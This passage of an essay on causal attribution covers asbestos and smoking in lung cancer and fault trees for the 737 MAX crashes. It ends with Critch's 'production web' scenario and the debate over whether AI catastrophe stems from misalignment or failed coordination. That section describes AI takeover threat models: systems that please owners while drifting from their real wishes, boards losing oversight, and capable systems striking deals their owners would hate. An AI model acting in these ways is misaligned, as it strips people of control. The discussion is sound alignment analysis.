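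However, the shares for two causes add up to more than 100 per cent only when the rate with both exposures is higher than the two single-exposure rates added together. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pooled results from 17 studies. In the cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, the risk was 2.72 times the baseline with asbestos alone, 6.42 times with smoking alone and 8.90 times with both. These figures give smoking a share of 69 per cent and asbestos 28 per cent, or 97 per cent in total. In the case-control studies, which start from people who already have the disease, the shares are 80 per cent for smoking and 35 per cent for asbestos, which total more than 100 per cent.

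The two causes' shares total only 97 per cent, but they must still overlap by about 8 per cent, because 11 per cent of the risk in that calculation is background that neither fix would remove.

Other studies disagree about the size of the overlap. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes*, an analysis of pooled case-control studies, found that the joint effect of smoking and asbestos in men was greater than the sum of their separate effects and was consistent with their product. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports a more-than-additive effect among British asbestos workers but none among Quebec miners. The figures of 90 and 80 per cent come from one group of heavily exposed men, so there is no reason to expect the same figures wherever people smoke and work with asbestos.

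Smoking's share of the risk was similar in a later cohort of insulators. Markowitz and colleagues (2013) compared more than 2,000 asbestos-exposed workers with about 50,000 others, using national death records that began in the early 1980s. According to Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers' lung cancer death risk*, asbestos multiplied the risk of dying from lung cancer by 5.2 among non-smokers, while smokers exposed to asbestos had more than 28 times the baseline risk. Smoking's share among workers with both exposures was therefore about 81 per cent. Smokers who also had asbestosis had 37 times the baseline risk. According to the review that divided the risk into parts, the joint effect in this cohort was additive for asbestos without asbestosis and more than additive with it. Much of the overlap in the earlier study may have come from men whose lungs were already scarred.

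According to The ASCO Post, the later study was limited because the researchers assessed smoking and asbestosis only once and some men in the comparison group may have been exposed to asbestos. That exposure would make asbestos look less harmful than it was.

In the later cohort, lung cancer deaths among insulators who quit smoking fell over the next ten years from 177 per 10,000, the figure for current smokers, to 90 per 10,000. Only men who had quit more than 30 years earlier had rates similar to those of men who had never smoked. A share of 80 or 90 per cent therefore measures the benefit of never starting to smoke, and a campaign to help workers quit will achieve less than that for a long time. It may still be the best fix for men who have breathed asbestos dust for decades, because nobody can undo that exposure. For someone entering the trade today, an employer can prevent the exposure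 altogether.

### Three objections to the model

Like the NESS test, the model seems to require determinism, since a complete pie inevitably produces the disease. Yet two men can smoke the same amount and breathe the same dust for the same number of years, and only one may get cancer. Defenders of the model reply that the two must have differed in some unmeasured component, such as a gene or an earlier illness. Rothman and Greenland accept that most of the components, and sometimes all of them, are unknown.

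This reply is a little too convenient, because one can always suppose another hidden slice. If some of the mutations that lead to cancer are truly random, no list of earlier conditions will guarantee the disease. One could treat the random mutation as a slice itself, but then the pie would be complete only once the mutation had occurred, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would. The calculations for the insulators do not depend on whether each death was inevitable, since 602 is more than ten times 58 either way.

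A more practical objection is that data on who falls ill rarely reveal the pies. A man who would get lung cancer if and only if he smoked, whether or not he was exposed to asbestos, may have one pie that includes smoking but has no slice for asbestos. Or he may have two, one with smoking and asbestos, the other with smoking and the *absence* of asbestos. The second arrangement is odd, but the model allows it, and *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* includes the absence of an exposure as a slice in one of its examples. Both arrangements predict the same result in every situation, so no experiment on exposures could tell them apart. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms often fit the same effect, and concludes that the model is more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data.

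Others are more optimistic. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* treats a synergy index above 1 as evidence of a distinct pie that needs all the exposures. For two exposures, the index is the extra risk from having both divided by the sum of the extra risks from each alone. For the insulators in the 1979 study, it is 591 divided by 159, or about 3.7.

A simple argument supports this interpretation for the insulators, even if an exposure sometimes protects people. If no worker's death had needed both exposures, everyone who died with both would also have died with smoking alone or with asbestos alone. The rate with both could then have been no higher than 123 plus 58, which is 181. It was 602, so at least 421 of every 602 deaths, or 70 per cent, needed both exposures. The argument assumes that the groups were comparable and treats yearly rates as risks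 over a fixed period, which is only approximately right. Within those limits, it shows that smoking and asbestos jointly caused many of the deaths, but not what else was in the pies or how the smoke and the fibres act together in the lung.

The last objection concerns individual cases. Suppose an insulator who smoked has died of lung cancer, and his widow asks how likely it is that asbestos was a cause. The 80 per cent figure is an average for a group, so the probability in his case could be different. Smoking's share, for instance, was about 90 per cent among insulators who smoked less than a pack a day and 94 per cent among those who smoked more. Unmeasured differences in dust exposure and susceptibility could matter much more.

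An attributable fraction can also miss deaths that an exposure brought forward. Suppose 100 men would all have died of lung cancer by the age of 80 without asbestos, and asbestos made each of them die of it five years sooner. A researcher who counted deaths up to the age of 80 would find 100 with or without asbestos and calculate an attributable fraction of zero. But Rothman and Greenland define a cause as something without which the disease would not have occurred *or would have occurred later*, and by that definition asbestos was a cause in all 100 cases.

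A defender of attributable fractions can reply that they are still informative about individuals. If the groups are comparable and the disease is fairly uncommon, the fraction is a rough minimum for the average probability that the exposure contributed. So the widow can reasonably start from 80 per cent, provided she treats it as a rough lower limit for men like her husband. The asbestos company would be wrong to reply that smoking was 90 per cent likely to be a cause, leaving at most 10 per cent for asbestos, because on the 1979 figures both were causes of most of these deaths.

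## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Epidemiologists seldom know all the causes that combine to produce a disease. Air accident investigators can usually find out more, because they have flight recorders, maintenance logs and design documents for a single event.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that the airline had been flying only since August. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a faulty sensor, a piece of software and an overloaded crew combined to cause the crash.

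The MAX has larger engines than older 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that these engines would affect its handling when the nose was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the older model that pilots needed no simulator training to switch. It works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. It activated based on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two sensors that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one.

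### Two flights with the same fault

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor because the captain's speed and altitude displays kept failing. The replacement fixed that problem but read about 21 degrees too high. Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had worked on it a year earlier and most likely miscalibrated it. KNKT found that one wrongly set switch on the company's test equipment could produce such an error, and that the company had no written instructions for using the equipment. A test after installation should have caught the mistake. The engineer had not recorded the readings but said the test had gone well, and the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

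On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, a false stall warning began just after take-off and MCAS started pushing the nose down. After 12 activations, and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the pilots switched off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser. They then adjusted the stabiliser with hand wheels for the rest of the flight and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the electric trim.

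The crew of flight 610 encountered the same fault the next morning. Whenever a pilot used the electric trim to bring the nose up, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. The captain kept trimming the nose up enough to hold altitude. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing, and the first officer trimmed too little. By the end, the force on the control column was 103 pounds, over the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft was still descending.

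Comparing the crash with different flights identifies different real causes, and finding one does not rule out the other. The same aircraft had landed safely with the same bad sensor the night before, so comparing only these two flights could suggest that the pilots were the cause. A comparison with older 737s points to the software instead. KNKT counted 25 false stall warnings in the 737 fleet over 17 years, mostly from failed angle-of-attack sensors, and the older models had no MCAS to push the nose down.

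### Did all nine factors have to happen?

KNKT listed nine contributing factors. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) repeats a New York Times report in which the investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said that all nine had to happen together and that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. He was therefore making nine one-fix claims, one for each factor. But an Associated Press story, which PBS published as *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (2019), has a weaker version, in which the accident "maybe" would not have happened if one of the nine had been absent.

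The report supports the weaker version. It defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. A condition can meet that definition without being necessary for the accident. Kompas' *Safety depends on coordination* (2019) says that no plane crash has ever had a single factor behind it. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how many factors someone would have had to remove to prevent a crash.

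A fault tree can separate the necessary conditions from the rest. As NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains, the analyst starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Two kinds of gate connect them. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. Here is a small tree for a crash that begins with a false reading:

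- MCAS forces the aircraft into a fatal dive (AND)
  - MCAS receives a false high reading (OR)
    - A bad sensor gets onto the aircraft (AND)
      - **R**: the repair shop miscalibrates it
      - **I**: nobody notices when installing it
    - **F**: a good sensor fails in flight
  - **S**: MCAS relies on that one sensor
  - **M**: MCAS can activate again and again
  - **C**: the crew does not regain control

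The tree leaves out ordinary conditions such as flaps that are up. In letters, the crash needs ((R and I) or F) and S and M and C. Multiplying out the "or" gives two minimal cut sets:

1. R, I, S, M and C
2. F, S, M and C

S, M and C are in both sets, so removing any one of them would prevent every crash of this kind. Removing R or I would disable only the first set.

| KNKT's contributing factor | Where it fits |
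|---|---|
| 1. Designers made wrong assumptions about how crews respond to malfunctions | Helps explain why S and M were in the design |
| 2. On those assumptions, and after an incomplete review, reliance on one sensor passed certification | Helps explain S |
| 3. MCAS relied on one sensor | Is S, in both sets |
| 4. Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS | Made C more likely |
| 5. The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work | Made C more likely and hid the bad sensor from maintenance staff |
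| 6. The repair shop miscalibrated the sensor and did not notice | Is R, in the first set only |
| 7. The installation test may not have been done properly, and the error went unnoticed | Is I, in the first set only |
| 8. The previous crew left the stall warning and the trim switches out of the log | Made C more likely and hid the bad sensor from maintenance staff |
| 9. The crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls | Is closest to C, in both sets, and includes M |

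Factors 4, 5 and 8 only raised the probability of a crash. The crew on the previous flight recovered without any guidance on MCAS and without the alert, so these gaps did not guarantee a crash. Filling them would not have guaranteed a safe flight either. With a full log entry, the maintenance staff in Jakarta might have found the bad sensor, or might still have missed it.

Boeing did not draw a fault tree for this hazard because it had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", and the rules required a fault tree only for the two worse classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification depended on C hardly ever happening. Boeing followed official guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds, and assumed that pilots would then trim away the force on the column. The output of an AND gate is practically impossible if one of its inputs is, so on that assumption a single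 sensor looked acceptable.

Boeing's simulator tests could not have exposed the mistake. They covered an activation that moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, the original limit, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Two uncorrected 2.5-degree activations were enough to reach the maximum nose-down position. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to correct each one by trimming.

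The classification also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. KNKT estimated that a sensor failed about once in every million flight hours on the MAX. A "major" failure is allowed once in 100,000 hours, so the single sensor easily met the requirement. If Boeing had classed the failure as "hazardous", the limit would have been once in 10 million hours, and the sensor would have failed ten times too often. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure in a young fleet, but the classification clearly mattered.

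### Instructions to crews, and the second crash

On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling pilots to treat unwanted stabiliser movement as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing had just published a bulletin with similar instructions. These instructions were aimed at C and did not change the single sensor or the repeated activations.

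Neither document mentioned MCAS. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA had removed the name from its draft. The agency reasoned that an unfamiliar name could confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise the runaway and respond to it rather than investigate MCAS. This reasoning has some merit, since the crew from Denpasar had saved their aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed.

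But that crew had needed nearly four minutes. In a classic runaway the stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped, let the pilots' trim override it and then started again. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the symptoms pilots would notice differed significantly from those of a runaway, and that the directive should have required training. Boeing did send airlines a description of MCAS three days after the directive, after many had asked for one.

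The FAA also produced a risk analysis, which FlightGlobal dates to 3 December 2018. It predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the problem. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the analysis assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of about 45 years. The FAA nevertheless kept the MAX flying while Boeing worked on the software. Aerospace America reports that the agency's head, Steve Dickson, later defended this decision by saying that the agency had believed the directive was enough. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds.

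Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's interim report, the crew tried to follow the directive. The left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated. The pilots switched off the electric trim about half a minute later, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. They could not turn the hand wheel against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down one last time.

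This was the second cut set. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the sensor failure, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. On either account, the Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, played no part in the failure. The FAA revoked the shop's repair certificate in October 2019, but flight 302 would have faced the same danger even if the FAA had done so years earlier.

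It remained true throughout that if every crew regained control, nobody would die in a crash of this kind. But the FAA could not make every crew regain control. It could only issue instructions that made recovery more likely. People who argue that a measure will deal with a harm because the harm would be gone without X often don't ask whether the measure removes X.

A second crash so soon was also very unlikely on the FAA's own figures. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 25 to 45 years at a constant risk, the few hundred then in service would together have had roughly a 1 or 2 per cent chance of a fatal accident in the four and a half months between the crashes, even without the directive. One crash cannot prove an estimate wrong, but it is more plausible that the FAA had badly underestimated the risk than that it was so unlucky.

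### What the redesign changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software and the agency had approved new training. The table shows what the main changes did to each set.

| Change | Condition | First set (bad repair) | Second set (failure in flight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | S | disabled | disabled |
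| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high | M | disabled | disabled |
| MCAS can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone | C | much less likely | much less likely |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft | C | less likely | less likely |
| Pilots practise in a simulator and use revised checklists | C | less likely | less likely |
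| Airlines test the sensors before the aircraft returns to service | R and I | less likely | no effect |

Either of the first two changes would have disabled both sets, if it worked as designed. But comparing the sensors and changing nothing else would still have been risky, because the original design had also looked safe on paper until pilots failed to behave as Boeing expected. Comparing the sensors also does nothing if both read too high by the same amount, perhaps because of a shared fault. In that case the limits on MCAS and the pilots' training still matter.

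### A panel with no bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a 737 MAX 9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled the space for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. All 177 people on board survived.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting the bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody inspected the work. The minimal cut set was roughly opening the plug, leaving the bolts out and not checking the work. It shares no member with either of the MCAS sets, and even a perfect redesign of MCAS could not have affected it.

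The claim that fixing MCAS would remove the harm is therefore plausible if "the harm" means crashes caused by MCAS, but false if it means any serious accident to a 737 MAX. After a crash, people can easily mistake the first claim for the second, because "making the MAX safe" can mean preventing either kind of harm.

One could reply that the three accidents shared an earlier cause in how Boeing was run and how the FAA supervised it. The House committee had blamed both for the crashes, and in its final report on the door plug, the safety board faulted Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers as well as the FAA's supervision. Better management might well have prevented all three accidents, but it is not a fix until someone specifies what the managers would have done differently. A rule requiring engineers to analyse repeated MCAS activations, for example, would not have made factory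 workers reinstall the door plug's bolts.

### The dispute over root causes

Accounts of the crashes differ in how far back they trace the cause. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) places the "root issue" in the flawed design and integration of MCAS, though it also mentions regulatory lapses and a breakdown in safety culture. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) says that MCAS caused both crashes and traces its design to competitive pressure. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The House committee said the crashes were not the result of any single failure.

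Root-cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing a failure back to something worth fixing. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who developed Toyota's production system, gave the classic example in *Toyota Production System* (1978). A machine stops because an overload has blown a fuse. The overload came from a bearing that was poorly lubricated because the oil pump was not working properly. The pump's shaft was worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. A mechanic who stops asking "why?" too early will replace the fuse or the shaft, and the machine will break down again within months, whereas fitting a strainer is a cheap and lasting fix.

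Ohno's argument applies well to the MAX. The engineer in Denpasar replaced a part, which cured the symptom but introduced a worse fault. Asking why one bad part could push the nose down leads to the software's reliance on a single sensor. Changing that software once for the whole fleet is more reliable than counting on every repair shop and crew to always do well. A defender of the method can add that it only had to find a cause that somebody could remove dependably and at a reasonable cost, not every cause.

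In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), which is about hospitals, Peerally and colleagues object that the name encourages investigators to look for a single cause, or very few, when accidents in health care usually have many interacting causes. They also complain that the analyses often lead to weak measures, such as reminders and more training. The FAA's first response to the Lion Air crash was a similar measure.

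The MAX tree shows how a chain of "whys" can end at a single cause. Asking why the first officer lost control leads to his training. Asking why the sensor was wrong leads to a test bench in Florida, and asking why MCAS relied on the sensor leads to the "major" rating in Boeing's hazard assessment. Each chain is correct, but the root cause an investigator finds depends on which question they ask. An investigator who works for the airline, the repair shop or the manufacturer may have a reason to prefer one question to another.

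Whether this does harm depends on the gates in the chain. The event above an AND gate needs every branch, so the investigator can follow one branch and ignore the others, as long as the fix it leads to works. At an OR gate, the investigator has to follow every branch, because any one of them can cause the event. The chain that ends at the test bench passes through an OR gate, where the other branch is a sensor that fails in flight. An airline that followed only that chain after the Lion Air crash would have checked the calibration of its sensors, found nothing wrong, and still have been at risk from the failure that brought down flight 302.

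## The "production web": is the failure one of alignment or of coordination?

The investigators of the 737 MAX crashes had flight recorders and maintenance logs, but nobody has such records for a catastrophe that AI might cause in future. Researchers instead write stories about how one could happen and argue over what would have to change to prevent it. One much-discussed story comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021 by Andrew Critch, who is interested in reducing AI races between companies and between nations. "Multipolar" here means that several powerful parties have advanced AI.

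In the story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and a new kind of manufacturing that can make almost anything. Another program automates engineering. Within a few years most of these companies have pensioned off all their workers, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

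Few people object at first, because goods are very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies, so regulators have no records they can follow. Antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

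Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations start covering the Earth with factories in the second year. These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

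Aligning or shutting down one company would therefore not be enough, because a competitor would take over its role. Likewise, the gang boss in Mackie's example would have sent other criminals if the police had arrested Smith and Jones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who advised Critch on the idea, argued that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulation and unions, explains such a failure better than the choices of particular firms. But Critch's main opponents asked what would happen if *every* company's system, not just one, did what its owners wanted.

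Other readers doubted the story for different reasons. One reviewer admired the post but thought it assumed an economy so efficient that a large share of companies always adopt whatever works best. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. Another reader pointed out that the slow versions require people to miss repeated chances to stop the process. These are reasons to think the whole story less likely, but they don't help us decide which of its causes a fix should remove.

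### What each side claimed

In his post, Critch suggested both giving every company and system strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to compete. He called the two kinds of intervention complementary and arguably necessary, so he did not present coordination as the only fix.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the systems in the story were misaligned with their users and owners in the usual sense. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the same point by asking why, if food and oxygen were running out, a system loyal to its shareholders wouldn't put as much effort into securing them as it put into building factories. He also asked why it wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

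Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of an automated chief executive that never disobeys it. At first the system meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a limit. Each system satisfies its owners well enough given what competitors are doing, but nobody wants the combined result.

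Christiano considered such a system a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps its owners content for the moment while moving further from what they really want. He concluded that the story is risky "precisely to the extent" that the systems are misaligned.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, compared it with a similar story by Christiano. Critch's story emphasised a failure of coordination, while Christiano's emphasised a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought both failures made the stories much more plausible, and that eliminating either one, or making it much less severe, would make the stories no longer very plausible. Critch agreed.

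Carl Shulman, a researcher who also joined the discussion, thought that reasonably effective methods for aligning one system with one person or organisation would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

These claims are easy to confuse because they all give alignment an important role. Let M mean that the companies' systems are seriously misaligned with their owners, K that the parties fail to coordinate, and H that humanity dies out as in the story. Shah's claim, without its hedges, is that H requires both M and K, which makes them joint causes. Christiano's claim, taken literally, is close to the material equivalence "H if and only if M". Critch's claim is that H can occur with K but without M, as long as "not M" means only that each system satisfies its owners.

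| M: misaligned systems | K: coordination failure | Shah | Christiano, taken literally | Critch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | harm | harm | harm |
| yes | no | no harm | harm | no harm |
| no | yes | no harm | no harm | harm possible |
| no | no | no harm | no harm | no harm |

Christiano's equivalence and Shah's claim both imply that coordination failure would be harmless as long as the systems were aligned. They differ about a world with misaligned systems and good coordination. If Shah is right, that world is safe from this particular harm, perhaps because the parties would agree not to deploy or even build such systems. Taken literally, Christiano's equivalence implies that it is as dangerous as a world with no coordination.

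The literal reading is probably unfair to Christiano. Elsewhere in the discussion he agreed that the ability to coordinate is a critical causal factor in almost any story about human extinction, and that parties who coordinate better are more likely to deploy aligned systems. A better reading is that poor coordination leads companies to deploy misaligned systems, which then cause the harm. Coordination is still a cause, but it acts only through alignment. Shulman described much the same chain when he said that competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. That statement is consistent with his claim about the supermajority of the risk, but someone who quoted only the claim about the supermajority could easily conclude that competition didn't matter.

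### What the probabilities measure

Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that this century two or more "cultures", such as the American and the Chinese, would each keep reducing their control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power or system would take over the world. He said both figures were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

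These numbers are for catastrophes grouped by how many parties were involved, not by cause, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that coordination is the bigger problem. If several countries raced and released misaligned systems, the resulting catastrophe would count towards the 10 per cent, although good alignment might have prevented it. Shulman thought such a catastrophe quite possible but still expected alignment to remove most of the risk.

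Suppose, for illustration, that the two risks are exactly 10 and 3 per cent and add up to 13. If good alignment removed three quarters of each, 3.25 per cent would remain. If good coordination removed nine tenths of the 10 per cent multi-party risk and none of the other, 4 per cent would remain. Alignment would then remove 75 per cent of the total risk and coordination 69 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent for the same reason as the shares for asbestos and smoking. So Shulman's supermajority claim about alignment could be true, and so could the same claim about coordination.

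### Whose wishes count?

A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or organisation it acts for wants. A company has shareholders, directors, customers and neighbours, and a system can serve some of them at the expense of others.

A company can raise its share price in ways that leave some of its shareholders worse off. One commenter on the post gave three examples: it can pollute the place where its shareholders live, exploit customers who also hold its shares, or ruin a competitor in which the same people have invested. A system that maximised the share price would satisfy a board that had asked for that, but Christiano could still call it misaligned with the shareholders. By profit he meant real resources delivered to shareholders, and he thought the main mystery of the story was why they received so little.

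In later replies, Critch described a case that does not depend on AI systems drifting. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them comes to care more about efficiency and power, and uses well-aligned AI to pursue those aims. Its companies grow faster, so the rival culture has to copy or invest in them to keep up. Over time, people who care mainly about power come to dominate both cultures. The problem in this case is the users' aims, which the AI serves as intended.

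Christiano asked why this group should win, since people who care about human welfare can also save, invest and buy efficient machines. Critch suggested that organisations with simple, shared aims might find it easier to cooperate. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its best methods to Chinese rivals would lose business, and its owners would have no reason to allow it. He did not see why American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate more readily than their governments, and Critch never produced a convincing example of how they would. This weakens the story considerably, because if power-seekers have no particular advantage, competition alone doesn't explain why they take over.

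### A war that loyal systems could start

Critch's post also contains a much faster story called "Flash War". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each configures its system to retaliate with its full arsenal if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch grants that one could call this an accident and that better detectors would make it less likely. But the false alarm would not start a war if the countries weren't deterring each other with threats of annihilation, so the false alarm and the policy of immediate retaliation jointly cause the war.

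Another participant adapted this story to test Shulman's view. In the new version, each country's leaders hand most military decisions to systems they wrongly believe to be very competent. The systems are mostly intent-aligned. They commit their countries to immediate retaliation, tell their leaders, and honestly persuade them that this is the safest strategy. Something then triggers the commitments. The leaders don't step in, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they think their systems still offer the best chance of survival. At every step, the leaders and the systems are all trying to do what is best for their own side.

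If this could happen, alignment is not enough to prevent every catastrophe of the kind Critch described. Intent alignment is defined by what a system tries to do, and a system can try hard and fail. But the example doesn't refute Shah, since his claim was about the production web and this is a different route to extinction.

Shulman replied that he found it implausible that anyone would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear weapons should not be terrible at forecasting the risk of nuclear war. He said bargaining might still break down and end in mutual destruction, but aligned systems should have warned their leaders with well-calibrated probabilities.

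It is a good reply, but it adds conditions to the fix. Alignment prevents the war only if the systems can forecast it, the leaders can tell whether the forecasts are any good, and the leaders act on the warnings. The other participant doubted the second condition. Leaders might see that a system outperforms people in many fields and wrongly assume it must do so in this one, especially if a rival is about to deploy its own. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already spent years testing how AI systems handle conflict, which is the kind of work Critch wanted more people to do.

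Shulman also conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks and wreck the world even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He was therefore not claiming that alignment removes all the risk. The flash war is a counterexample to that claim, but only slight evidence against the weaker claim that alignment removes most of the risk. Refuting the weaker claim would require showing that such wars make up a large part of the total risk, which nobody in the discussion did.

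### Would aligned systems do the coordinating?

Several participants made a different argument for putting alignment first. Kosoy suggested that people with aligned systems could ask them to design more cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. Another commenter wondered why the automated chief executives in the story don't explain the danger to their boards, propose a way to avoid it, and negotiate with other companies that have reached the same conclusion.

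On this view, alignment removes M and also leads to the removal of K, just as preventing the wicket-keeper's injury would have saved the match by preventing two misfortunes. But the earlier claims don't entail that aligned systems will produce coordination. That is an empirical prediction, and it could be wrong even if Shah is right that either fix would be enough. If it is correct, coordination still matters, because some of alignment's value would come from preventing a dangerous coordination failure.

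Aligned advisers would remove some obstacles. Parties often fail to agree because they misjudge each other or don't see a disaster coming, and honest, capable advice would help with both. Shulman expected such advice to work well between great powers. He argued that the governments with the power to force a slowdown are few enough to bargain with one another. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much lesser dangers than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their own advisers told them that they were about to die, they would have strong reason to make a deal.

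It is much harder to see how good advice alone would help thousands of companies. To see why, suppose that a company gains 10 by dropping its check-ins and causes damage of 100 by doing so, spread evenly over all the companies.

| Number of companies | Its own share of the damage it causes | Net effect on a company of dropping its check-ins | Result for each if all do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | loses 10 | loses 90 |
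| 50 | 2 | gains 8 | loses 90 |

With five companies, each has a reason to keep its check-ins even without an agreement, but with 50, each is better off dropping them whatever the others do. All 50 are far worse off when everyone drops them. A perfectly loyal adviser to one of the 50 boards would understand this and still have to recommend dropping the check-ins, unless it could offer the board a binding agreement. Such an agreement needs a way to check compliance and punish violations. It may also need a change in the law, since antitrust rules restrict agreements between competitors, as Critch noted.

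Consistent with this arithmetic, a later post about AI that follows its owners' orders, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, concludes that humanity could survive human-controlled superintelligent systems if there were only a handful, held by a few governments. Shulman qualified his own optimism in a similar way, saying the balance could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before the leading powers could stop them.

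AI might also help with enforcement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese systems together design a new system whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty. This example gives the argument only limited support, because the Chinese system in that ending is misaligned with its own government. The two systems can make the deal because they are very capable, and capable systems might also make deals with each other that their owners would hate.

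Shulman also thought that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between people, while the technology was still in development. Aligned systems would not exist yet, so companies that needed to coordinate in order to take enough time over alignment couldn't rely on those systems for help.

### When alignment is a matter of degree

Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano came from their use of the word "aligned". Critch accused Christiano of treating it as a yes-or-no property. Critch preferred to treat it as a quantity, because researchers find ways to make systems *more* aligned rather than ways to guarantee perfect alignment. He thought it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, and compared 1 to the millionth power, which is 1, with 0.9999 to the millionth power, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

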